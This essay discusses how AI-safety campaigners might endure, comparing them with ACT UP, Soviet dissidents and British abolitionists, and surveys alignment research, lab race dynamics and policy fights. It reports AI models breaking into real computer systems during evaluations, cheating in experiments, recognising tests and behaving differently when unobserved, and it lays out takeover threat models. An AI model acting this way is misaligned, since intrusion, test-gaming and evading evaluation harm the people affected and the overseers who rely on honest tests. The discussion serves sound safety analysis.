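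Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. A better reconstruction means the description contains more information about the activity. In a safety check of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. He also says that alignment training often generalises poorly, with attempts to shape Claude's character changing its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

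In July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during security evaluations. The company had switched off some safeguards for the evaluations, and a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) nevertheless attributes these incidents, and another during British government testing, partly to two alignment problems: the models reasoned towards conclusions that suited them, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

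In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger thought that current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. The two views are consistent, so an alignment researcher can have a good month by ordinary professional standards, with a clever method, a falling error rate and colleagues who want to use her work, and be no less afraid at the end of it. She can be absorbed in the work even if the error rate measures the wrong thing, but progress is a reason for comfort only if it measures the right one.

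Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that alignment can ever be finished. He argues that human values differ and change, and that even well-aligned systems might do harm together. Computer scientists have also proved that checking even simple properties of a neural network can be intractable in the worst case, though he acknowledges that this does not make every particular system hard to check. He concludes that safety needs continuous work, which no single discovery will end.

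The 1996 breakthrough in AIDS treatment did not cure HIV. People with the virus have to keep taking the drugs, and doctors have to watch for resistance. Activists who had wanted a cure still had good reason to celebrate. Alignment methods that need constant maintenance would disappoint anyone waiting for the problem to be solved, but researchers might likewise settle for them, provided that they work well enough on the first systems capable of taking over.

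### Whether mathematical proofs offer hope

Mathematics now has the most striking examples of sudden success on problems that no one had been able to solve. Aaronson reports that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing to produce its 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In October, OpenAI released 372 AI-written papers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

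Many people took the proof as a bad sign, because an AI that can do this may soon be able to improve AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that it means less time. But he thinks people who became more pessimistic about the outcome are overlooking that, luckily, AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world. Claude worked through 175,000 files for the proof. It did not give up or persuade Alpöge to try something easier, and as far as anyone knows, it did not hack into a university to look for answers. The usual objection to using AI for alignment research is that any system clever enough to do it would be too dangerous to trust. Snider thinks the proof is evidence that there is a window in which such a system can be trusted.

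The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens one argument for despair about alignment, which is that human researchers have worked on it for about twenty years without solving it. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a long record of human failure is now much weaker evidence that a problem will stay unsolved.

However, Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A reader can know the proof is valid without trusting Claude's motives or even understanding the argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks like this "crisp". Much of alignment is "fuzzy", meaning it has no clear criteria for success and experts may reasonably disagree. Nobody can safely put a superintelligence in charge of something important to see whether it turns on people, so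 researchers have to test weaker systems in artificial situations and judge what the results imply.

AI could make those judgements worse. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that a system trained to win human approval will tend to make mistakes that humans don't notice, and that this could happen without any intention to deceive. They also worry about how people combine the results of different tests. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can recognise all ten as tests and behave well in them, the true figure is about 5%, and an eleventh test of the same kind won't help.

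AI has so far automated work on crisp problems, those that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception and flattery. The agents found methods that reduced all ten, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods each time, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

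Fast progress on the measurable parts of alignment therefore looks likely, and some of it has happened. Whether that would be enough depends partly on whether the other parts can be solved. One reader told Snider that the proof is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. But the reader suspected that no lasting form of alignment exists, in which case a superhuman alignment researcher would report this and, if told to try harder, do its best. No one has proven this either way, and the reader admitted it was only an intuition. AIDS patients in 1993 also did not know whether a lasting treatment was possible, but they would have known within months if they had one, while people trying to align a superintelligence may not find out that soon whether they have succeeded.

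### MIRI's turn to politics

One reply is that governments could halt AI development without waiting for a scientific discovery. MIRI, which had spent most of its history on research, took this view when it changed its strategy.

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began another technical research programme in 2017, but by the end of 2020 Nate Soares had concluded that the programme had "largely failed". In early 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its attempts to reach the public had gone better than expected. It still thought that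 political efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

Persuasion cannot solve a technical problem, but it matters again if the goal is a halt. Partial results matter again too, because MIRI's fallback was an "off switch", the legal and technical means for governments to shut down dangerous projects later if they choose. A government either has that ability or lacks it, so campaigners could tell whether they had succeeded. Campaigning for a halt is more like campaigning to ban the slave trade than like searching for a drug, even though several rival governments would have to agree.

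But MIRI wants a halt to last until people understand these systems far better and, as Großmann notes, still says that development should not resume until alignment is solved. A halt would therefore postpone the technical problem, though the extra time might help alignment researchers more than the money and better rules that ACT UP won helped AIDS researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares even thought that people should first find ways to make themselves smarter and leave alignment to those who succeed, a plan that would require decades.

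Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the change of strategy in a footnote to the announcement. She argued that research was still the institute's greater strength beyond the short term, and she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years. She also thought that government advisers lacked both well-grounded technical evidence of the danger and good ways to measure safety that regulators could use. Persuading a government to limit AI may therefore require research that nobody has finished.

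## Whether there is an opponent to resist and outlast

Thiergart hoped to influence decision-makers at AI companies, but other campaigners see those people as opponents they must defeat. Which view campaigners take affects their endurance as well as their tactics. Campaigners who face an oppressor can draw strength from anger at the people responsible and hope that the oppressor's power will decay while the campaign survives.

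A campaign can have an opponent to resist without having one it can outlast. ACT UP's members were angry with officials and drug companies, but HIV was not going to weaken if they waited. The Soviet dissidents opposed a state that eventually collapsed, although few of them expected it to.

### Somebody to be angry with

To learn how ordinary people come to think they should act on a political issue, the sociologist William Gamson had 188 working people from around Boston discuss issues such as nuclear power and affirmative action in 37 small groups. In *Talking Politics* (1992), he argued that people are ready to act together when they believe that somebody is doing wrong, that they can do something about it, and that there is an "us" opposed to a "them". He called the belief in wrongdoing the injustice frame, and thought it had to include indignation as well as a judgement that something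 is unfair.

Indignation needs a target. A farmer whose crops fail in a drought may lose as much as one whose land a company has poisoned, but only the second has anyone to be indignant with. Gamson thought that people who blame their suffering on impersonal forces, such as nature, luck or "the system", tend to conclude that they can't change it and should make the best of it. The culprits can be greedy or indifferent rather than malicious. Gamson allowed that they might also be under heavy pressure from others, provided that they play some part in causing the harm or keeping it going.

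People often cite race dynamics to explain why nobody in particular is to blame for the danger from AI. By Gamson's standard, a chief executive who feels trapped in a race can still be a target for anger, because he is one of the people racing. But campaigners who talk about the race as if nobody were causing it should expect their listeners to resign themselves to it.

Gamson also warned that people can be furious with the wrong target, and that a concrete target appeals to them even if it has little to do with the real cause. ACT UP's members had to work out whom to blame. Gamson's son Joshua, also a sociologist, observed the San Francisco group in the late 1980s and found that its enemy was sometimes a clear one, such as a drug company, and sometimes as vague as society's idea of who counts as normal. The people the group shouted at hadn't created the virus, but they could have done more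 about it, and that was enough to keep members angry for years.

### How much anger predicts

Psychologists have tried to measure how strongly a sense of injustice goes with protest. The standard summary, *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008), pooled 182 results from earlier research. Of these, 65 concerned injustice, 53 efficacy and 64 identity, meaning how strongly people identified with the group that was protesting or had been wronged. The average correlations with collective action were 0.35 for injustice, 0.34 for efficacy and 0.38 for identity, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

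These are medium-sized effects. A correlation of 0.35 means that differences in people's sense of injustice account for about 12% of the differences in how much they protest. If both follow a bell curve, around 61% of people with an above-average sense of injustice will also protest more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Injustice, efficacy and identity each still had a medium-sized effect when van Zomeren and colleagues controlled for the other two, so if a campaign lost its injustice frame, efficacy and identity would not fully replace it.

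As Gamson would have expected, feeling an injustice predicted action better than merely perceiving one. The feeling often depends on a comparison. In a study of American soldiers in the Second World War, military policemen were happier about promotion than airmen, even though the airmen rose much faster, because each group compared itself with its own colleagues. Extinction is therefore an odd grievance, because if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left better off than anybody else. Campaigners have to compare people's positions before the disaster, when a few companies collect the money and everyone shares the risk.

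The analysis also separated disadvantages tied to a particular event or policy from structural ones, such as long-standing discrimination. Injustice and efficacy predicted action against the first kind better than the second, while identity predicted both. Structural wrongs take generations to end, so belonging to a group may matter more than anger in a long campaign. This evidence is only suggestive, because much of this research measured people's willingness to act or their participation at one time, which does not show who would still be taking part ten years later.

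### The Soviet dissidents

In 1965 the Soviet authorities arrested two writers, Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, for publishing satirical fiction abroad. Alexander Volpin, a mathematician who had already been through a psychiatric hospital and internal exile, had been reading the Soviet constitution, which promised freedom of speech and assembly and required open trials. On 5 December, Constitution Day, he and others gathered on Pushkin Square in Moscow to demand that the writers' trial be public. On a banner, they asked the state to respect its own constitution. In *A Fight within the Law*, Matus calls Volpin's idea "civil obedience". The dissidents would behave as though the law meant what it said, and ask the government to do the same.

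The Soviet dissident movement was small. Andrei Amalrik, a historian who belonged to it, counted 738 people who had signed letters protesting the 1968 trial of four dissidents. That was about one Soviet citizen in 325,000, and nearly half of the signers were academics.

The Soviet dissidents' strategy of holding the state to its own laws "failed over and over again", the historian Benjamin Nathans told Popp in *And Yet, They Persisted*. Courts convicted the protesters, and no open letter ever received a written reply. The dissidents then appealed to the human rights agreements that Moscow had signed, which won them much more attention in the West but also made them more dangerous to the Kremlin. Because public trials made martyrs, the KGB turned increasingly to punishments outside the courts, so in the short run the state became less law-abiding. By about 1982 the KGB had destroyed the movement.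 By then more than half its members had been forced to emigrate, according to Nathans's interview in the Sakharov Foundation's *A new book "To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause"*, and most of the others were in labour camps or internal exile.

The dissidents' favourite toast was "to the success of our hopeless cause", and Nathans used it as the title of his 2024 history of the movement. He describes them as trying to avoid both what they called "dogmatic pessimism" and "pathological optimism".

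The Soviet Union fell apart nine years after the KGB had suppressed the dissident movement. Nathans thinks the dissidents contributed to the collapse by repeatedly showing that the state would not obey its own laws, but that the failing economy probably mattered more. Some of their vocabulary, such as *glasnost* (openness), reached Gorbachev, who wanted to renew the system but ended up undoing it.

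### Whether they were waiting for the regime to fall

Amalrik did predict a collapse, in an essay he finished in 1969 called *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* He had first thought of 1980, but a friend suggested George Orwell's year. He thought the ageing bureaucracy wanted only to keep things as they were, and he expected a war with China to break it, after which the non-Russian republics would leave. The war never happened and the date was seven years too early, but the republics did leave. Amalrik spent years in camps and exile for his writing, emigrated in 1976, and died in a car crash in Spain in 1980.

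He was unusual. Nathans says that, with "a tiny handful of exceptions", the dissidents did not imagine that anyone could overthrow a government that had survived Hitler's invasion, and they did not want the violence they thought it would take. So expecting to outlast the regime can't be what kept most of them going, and as an organised movement they didn't outlast it.

The dissidents' statements at the time suggest other motives. The eight people who protested on Red Square against the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Larisa Bogoraz among them, knew they would be arrested, and the KGB reached them within minutes. An essay on Nathans's book in the Claremont Review of Books quotes one of them telling the court, "For ten minutes I was a citizen." Another said five minutes of freedom were worth years in prison. Even Amalrik, who thought the state was doomed, wrote that signing a petition might make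 no political difference and still free the signer from a lifetime of saying one thing and thinking another. Friendship also mattered. Nathans traces the movement to small circles of people who knew and trusted each other well, and Matus stresses how much it relied on them.

Court speeches and memoirs come mostly from people who persisted, so they may overstate how well integrity works. Some dissidents left room for a surprise without expecting one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before becoming the best-known dissident, spoke of history as a mole that digs unseen. This is a weaker belief than Susan B. Anthony's certainty that failure was impossible, but it lets people go on when they see no progress. Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who became president, likewise distinguished hope from expecting things to turn out well.

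The Soviet state gave dissidents no prospect of outliving it, but it did give them something to refuse, because it kept asking them to lie. Nathans found that people often became dissidents after a morally compromising demand, such as the KGB pressing them to inform on their friends. Refusing was frightening, and it showed them what kind of people they were. Someone who signs a petition about AI in California risks nothing and may feel little as a result. The people in AI who face this kind of test mostly work at the AI companies.

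### The case for naming the companies

In November, a former campaign manager for Zohran Mamdani, the left-wing mayor of New York, offered the AI safety community advice from the populist left. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues that campaigners must be clear about who their opponents are. Any rule that seriously reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, would also seriously reduce the companies' profits, so campaigners should expect neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to help when real limits are under discussion. The post suggests that the idea of Anthropic as the good company may be just a "hollow branding exercise", and points out that OpenAI once presented itself the same way.

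There is good evidence that AI campaigners have at least some opponents to resist. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to a political network that opposes state regulation of AI. Two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million each. These are identifiable people spending money to prevent rules that campaigners want, which gives the movement a very clear injustice frame.

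It also seems to work in elections. Gage lists "AI Populists" separately from the "AI Safety" faction and reports that two populist groups tried to defeat 11 candidates in the midterms, all of whom lost. Guardrails Alliance, which the former campaign manager now advises, had targeted five of them. Some would probably have lost anyway in a year when the winning party took both houses by wide margins. Voters also voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, though many of them may have been thinking about electricity and water.

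Others direct the complaint at the safety movement itself. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) wants people who put humanity first to take the lead instead.

### A race among people who share the fear

The other side of the dispute starts from how many people inside the companies agree with the campaigners. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees, has 1,171 signatories, about a third of whom work at OpenAI. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The statement says that each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

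Their employers said much the same in September, when all four of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The endorsements began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that describes a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside the company, and asked for the other steps, which would limit the pace of progress, to be taken jointly.

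Whether this is a race among frightened people or a struggle against greedy ones depends on what a developer would do if it could count on its rivals to slow down. Suppose two developers each rank the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) upwards. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters.

| Outcome for one developer | If it mainly fears catastrophe | If it mainly wants the lead |
|---|---|---|
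| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races while the rival slows | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while the rival races | 1 | 1 |

A developer that mainly wants the lead should race whatever its rival does, since racing gets it 5 instead of 4 if the rival slows down and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Only a law or some other penalty would give it a reason to slow down. With these numbers, a frightened developer should slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one half.

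Rivals are harder to trust when there are more of them. A developer might have three rivals, any one of which can spoil a slowdown by racing. If it thinks each is 80% likely to keep its word, the chance that all three will is only 51%. At 75% each, the chance is 42%, and even a frightened developer should race.

The two kinds of developer look the same from outside because both are racing. Mamdani's former campaign manager in effect puts every company in the right-hand column. Amodei puts his own in the left-hand column, with reservations. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also admitted that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field.

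Under Gamson's theory, campaigners can be angry at a developer without first settling whether it races out of fear, because a frightened executive who keeps racing still has a part in the harm. But the right response depends on the motive, since penalties work on both kinds of developer and reassurance works only on the frightened kind.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

Six days after the executives agreed that development should slow, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which gives customers less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports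 that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the July statement, so they are treating a request by staff for government help as evidence of a conspiracy.

The plaintiffs object to private agreements between companies, but not to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Slowing down alone is the outcome each developer likes least in the table. The plaintiffs would let a developer choose it, but would forbid the promise that makes a better outcome safe to choose.

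Amodei had anticipated the problem and written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has been hard on the technology industry, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption, because they might collude to stifle competition.

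Hawley's suspicion is reasonable. Companies that agree to sell less of something usually do it to raise prices, and "safety" would be a convenient excuse. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the campaigners' fear, saying AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements control its safety. He and Amodei could probably agree on much of the danger. People tend to see an agreement between the companies as a plot if they think the companies are the enemy, and as the way out if they think the problem is a race.

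Legislation would avoid the difficulty, since a law that binds every company doesn't require a private promise. That is one reason to prefer it to a gentlemen's agreement, but Congress would decide the timing.

### Working for a company one fears

Dissidents knew which side they were on, but a researcher who joins an AI company to make it safer may spend years unsure whether she is reducing the danger or adding to it. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describes how Jacob Coxon, whose resignation helped start the September debate, had spent three years training large models to be more capable.

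Zarkesh (2026), another former Anthropic employee, describes this doubt from the inside in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh recalls joining in October 2024, partly out of belief in the company's altruism, and leaving about two years later, no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. The company justifies staying at the frontier by arguing that its rivals would be worse, which gives its staff a motive to think badly of them. Zarkesh writes that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". If OpenAI turns out to be run by people with similar fears, it becomes harder to say why Anthropic has to beat it.

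An opponent can also help people inside the AI companies endure. A tired engineer at Anthropic can tell herself that someone less careful will win if she stops, and an engineer at OpenAI can presumably say the same about Anthropic. The belief keeps both of them at work and keeps the race going. Vladimir Bukovsky, who spent about twelve years in Soviet prisons, camps and psychiatric hospitals, listed the excuses people gave for going along with the system. According to the Claremont Review of Books, one was that if they didn't, someone else would. Such excuses persuade people because they are partly true, and this one may be truer in a race between companies than it was under the Soviet system.

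Zarkesh still credits Anthropic with a good deal, including delaying the training of its next frontier model and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. People who have left a company they loved are often too harsh or too kind about it, so a letter that is both critical and affectionate is more persuasive.

Staying is also a strain. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three dispute the accounts of their conduct circulating at the time and say that they acted within the company's norms as they then stood. They write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak up or work with outside experts because nobody knows any more what is allowed.

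They also write that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives". When a state expelled a dissident from his job, he lost his income and often his freedom, but the expulsion confirmed what he believed about the state. People who lose their jobs at a company they were trying to save get no such clear confirmation, and they lose their colleagues and their work at once, two of the sources of endurance that don't depend on winning.

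### When waiting helps the other side

Even if the Soviet dissidents had only been able to stay alive, and had made no progress by 1975, they would have been in a better position by 1985. Nobody planned on it, but the economy was getting worse, the leaders were getting older, and fewer people believed the slogans each year.

AI is changing in the opposite direction. Amodei thinks progress has become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, but in September he worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, campaigners who survive the next five years without winning will face something far stronger than they do now.

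Outlasting a company wouldn't help much either. When the Soviet Communist Party fell, no rival party was ready to run the same camps. But if OpenAI went bankrupt, its competitors could hire its researchers and buy its chips, so campaigners would still face the same danger.

*The current AI strategic landscape*, written by a lifelong campaigner on inequality and emissions, describes the usual contest of people and experts against corporations and governments. The post says this contest is "slow going" at best, and there is probably no time for that. Mamdani's former campaign manager, by contrast, expects a decades-long struggle after the first laws pass. Both could be right if the early laws provide enough time to pass the later ones.

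Delay by the developers is different, and most campaigners are asking for it. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the models for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that with today's models, even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. Campaigners can't gain this time just by waiting, as they might wait for an old dictator to die. The companies have to agree to slow down or be made to.

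### What anger costs

Anger is most useful when campaigners can win without their opponents' consent. Parliament could ban the slave trade over the traders' objections, and Congress could pass an AI law even if AI companies objected. But regulators would still need to understand AI, and most people who understand it work for those companies.

OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, which show roughly how fast its underlying models are improving. Zarkesh says frontier labs guard this kind of information more closely than almost anything else, and calls its release "a true olive branch". OpenAI may also have expected to benefit from a speed limit based on these figures. Campaigners who are sure the company is an enemy will see only that motive. If they are wrong, they will have punished a company for doing what they wanted, and other labs will notice.

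Hostility can also lose a campaign its allies inside the companies. Staff told outsiders much of what the public now knows about the danger, and many signed the July statement. An engineer who hears everyone at her company called a murderer has less reason to sign the next one. But a campaign that goes easy on the companies to avoid offending their staff may end up asking only for things the companies don't mind giving.

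The most extreme form of opposition is violence. After one attack, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described members of the public celebrating while safety insiders condemned it. Transformer also reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to an activist, reportedly a member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Transformer argues that experts raised the alarm before anyone had built a broad coalition to turn people's anger into politics, which is nearly the opposite of saying that campaigners should stop stirring up anger. Frightened young men are probably less dangerous when they can take their fears to something like a union meeting instead of only a forum.

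The dissidents opposed powerful people without treating all of them as monsters. Many had been sincere believers in Soviet ideals, and they asked officials to keep promises the state had made. Campaigners can do the same with AI companies, which have made many promises and broken some. Zarkesh notes that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired used the dissidents' method in their letter. They asked the company to honour Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access, and told their former colleagues that they had "the utmost respect" for them.

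## A failure that allows no second attempt

The researchers OpenAI fired can repeat their request if the company ignores it. In 1805 the British abolitionists' bill failed for the eleventh time in 15 years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*, but they kept trying and won two years later. People who expect AI to kill everyone think one failure could leave nobody to try again.

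### The votes on the slave trade

In the table below, the vote counts for 1791, 1793 and 1796 to 1798 come from Anthis and Anthis, and the count for 1807 from UK Parliament. Sources differ on some other years, partly because the Commons often voted several times on the same bill. Each defeat left the abolitionists with something they could use later, even if only a lesson.

| Year | Proposal | Result | What the abolitionists kept or learned |
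|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | End the trade | Commons rejected it, 163–88 | Thousands of pages of testimony |
| 1792 | End it gradually | Commons approved, 230–85; the Lords stalled | A formal declaration that the trade should end |
| 1793 | End sales to foreign colonies | Commons rejected it, 31–29 | A narrower bill could come close |
| 1794 | End sales to foreign colonies | Commons approved; the Lords rejected it | They needed allies in the Lords |
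| 1795 | End the trade | Commons rejected it, 78–57 | The Commons would not act on its own declaration |
| 1796 | End the trade in 1797 | Commons rejected it, 74–70 | A few absent supporters could decide the result |
| 1797 and 1798 | End the trade | Commons rejected it, 82–74 and 87–83 | Their support survived the war with France |
| 1799 | End the trade | Commons rejected it; records disagree on the count | Annual bills had stopped gaining ground |
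| 1804 | End the trade | Commons approved, 69–36; the Lords postponed it | New Irish members favoured abolition |
| 1805 | End the trade | Commons rejected it, 77–70 | Supporters had taken victory for granted |
| 1806 | End sales to foreign colonies | Both houses approved | A large part of the trade became illegal |
| 1807 | End the trade | Commons approved, 283–16, and it became law | |

The abolition committee expected to lose the 1791 vote, and afterwards it published resolutions calling it "a delay, rather than a defeat". It wrote them to rally supporters, so they may exaggerate its members' confidence, but the members went straight back to work. Thomas Clarkson condensed the testimony into a short book and travelled about 6,000 miles to promote it. He estimated that 300,000 people had given up West Indian sugar. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions, about five times as many as in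 1788, and more people signed them than could vote.

Henry Dundas, the home secretary, then persuaded the Commons to add the word "gradually" to William Wilberforce's motion to abolish the slave trade. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, found that Dundas was negotiating with the planters' side in London within days. Jamaica's agent there first reported the vote as bad news, but soon noticed that the winners "know not what to do with it". The Commons voted for the trade to end on 1 January 1796, and the Lords held hearings until the session ran out. In 1796 Dundas spoke against a bill that would have ended the trade the following year.

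The abolitionists' opponents sometimes gave them material for later arguments. In 1797 an MP who was against immediate abolition persuaded the Commons to ask the colonies to treat slaves better, so that planters would eventually need no more captives from Africa. Some islands replied that the trade was their birthright. Wilberforce was still using that reply in 1806 against people who wanted to leave the matter to the planters.

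The narrower bill of 1793 and 1794 may have been the most valuable thing the abolitionists kept. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen advised Wilberforce to propose a similar bill as a wartime measure against France and its allies. The attorney general introduced it, and Wilberforce said nothing in the debate. Historians' estimates of the share of the British slave trade it stopped range from a quarter to three-quarters.

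The abolitionists were slower to learn to make sure their supporters turned up to vote. They lost by four votes in 1796, reportedly because several supporters had gone to the opera. In 1805 they lost by seven, after nine members who had never missed a vote on the question stayed away because they thought the bill was safe. In 1807 the committee rented a house in Downing Street to lobby MPs more easily.

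The prospect of another vote did not sustain everyone. By 1794 the committee thought it had to either work without hope or wait for something to change, and Clarkson's health failed that year. Wilberforce brought no bill from 1800 to 1803. When Clarkson toured the country again, he found that young people knew little about the issue. Many of his witnesses had died or moved away, so he had to look for new ones. But Parliament still met every year, and the committee could send it another bill.

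### Winning once and surviving every time

Suppose each attempt to pass a law has a 5% chance of success, regardless of how the other attempts turn out. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%.

Now suppose the world goes through 20 dangerous episodes, each with a 5% chance of ruin. The chance of surviving all of them is the same 36%. Abolitionists needed only one of 20 attempts to succeed, but the world would need to survive all 20 episodes.

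Nuclear war is a failure that allows no second attempt. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The nuclear freeze campaign could lose a vote and try again the next year, but if Petrov's superiors had retaliated, nobody could have gone back to prevent it. The weapons remain after each crisis that ends peacefully, so a later crisis could still lead to war.

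Pessimists about AI see each more capable system in much the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the first system that can take over to do it, and would therefore consider the calculation's 5% risk per system far too optimistic.

Neither abolition nor nuclear war really fits the independence assumption. Many of the same MPs voted on the slave trade year after year, so whatever defeated one bill often defeated the next. Suppose a campaigner thinks her cause is equally likely to be hopeless or to have a 10% chance at each attempt. Her chance on the first attempt is still 5%, but her chance of winning at least once in 20 attempts is 44%, compared with 64% if the attempts were independent. The same uncertainty about a danger raises the chance of surviving 20 episodes from 36% to 56%, because there may be no danger at all.

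People also learn from experience, and the danger can grow. The next table starts with a 5% risk and changes it after each episode.

| Change in the risk after each episode | Chance of surviving 20 episodes |
|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth | 64% |
| Stays the same | 36% |
| Rises by a tenth | 4% |

If each episode carries a 5% risk of unrecoverable failure, the chance of surviving 100 episodes is under 1%. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth after each episode, the chance of surviving them all is about 60%, even if they never end. The long-run outlook therefore depends less on today's risk than on whether people learn faster than the danger grows.

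A political victory may have to survive repeated tests. France freed the slaves in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored slavery in 1802. A treaty to halt AI would have to hold every year until researchers knew how to continue safely. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 20 years would be about 36%.

### The first attempt that matters

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that researchers have to solve alignment before they can test the solution on an AI system strong enough to overpower people. While a system is too weak to do that, its developers can study its failures, retrain it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to stop them, they can do none of this without its cooperation, so they can't correct its goals if those turn out to be wrong.

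All the practice therefore takes place on systems that could not take over even if they tried. Similarly, a bank that watches a clerk handle £100 learns little about what he would do if he could empty every account and leave nobody to prosecute him. A stronger AI system would have options that weaker ones never had, and it might be better at recognising a test. In a mild example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers partly suppressed its sense of being tested.

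Engineers usually make dangerous things safe by studying how they fail. Aircraft designers learned from crashes because each crash left other designers alive to study it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI failure that matters most will leave no developers alive to learn from it.

If AI systems keep improving, it is hard to deny that one of them will eventually be the first that could take over. The argument also depends on a much less certain claim, that methods that worked on the previous system will fail on this one. If abilities grow in small steps, the first dangerous system will closely resemble the last harmless one, so the same methods may well keep it in check. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that small steps in training can still produce large changes in what a system can do, especially once AI systems are designing their successors.

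Someone who accepts the argument can still benefit from failed experiments, as an abolitionist could from a failed bill. A researcher whose method fails on today's models can publish the result and try something else, but she may not get that chance with the system she fears most.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to have plenty of time to correct their mistakes. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world through people and institutions that take time to adopt it. They count even electricity and the internet as normal. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them.

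Critics of the first-attempt argument reply that people don't give a system control of anything important until it has performed reliably in smaller matters. They expect a badly designed system to fail while the stakes are still low. They also distinguish capability from power. A system that is better than any human at planning a takeover still needs money, access and permissions, which people can withhold.

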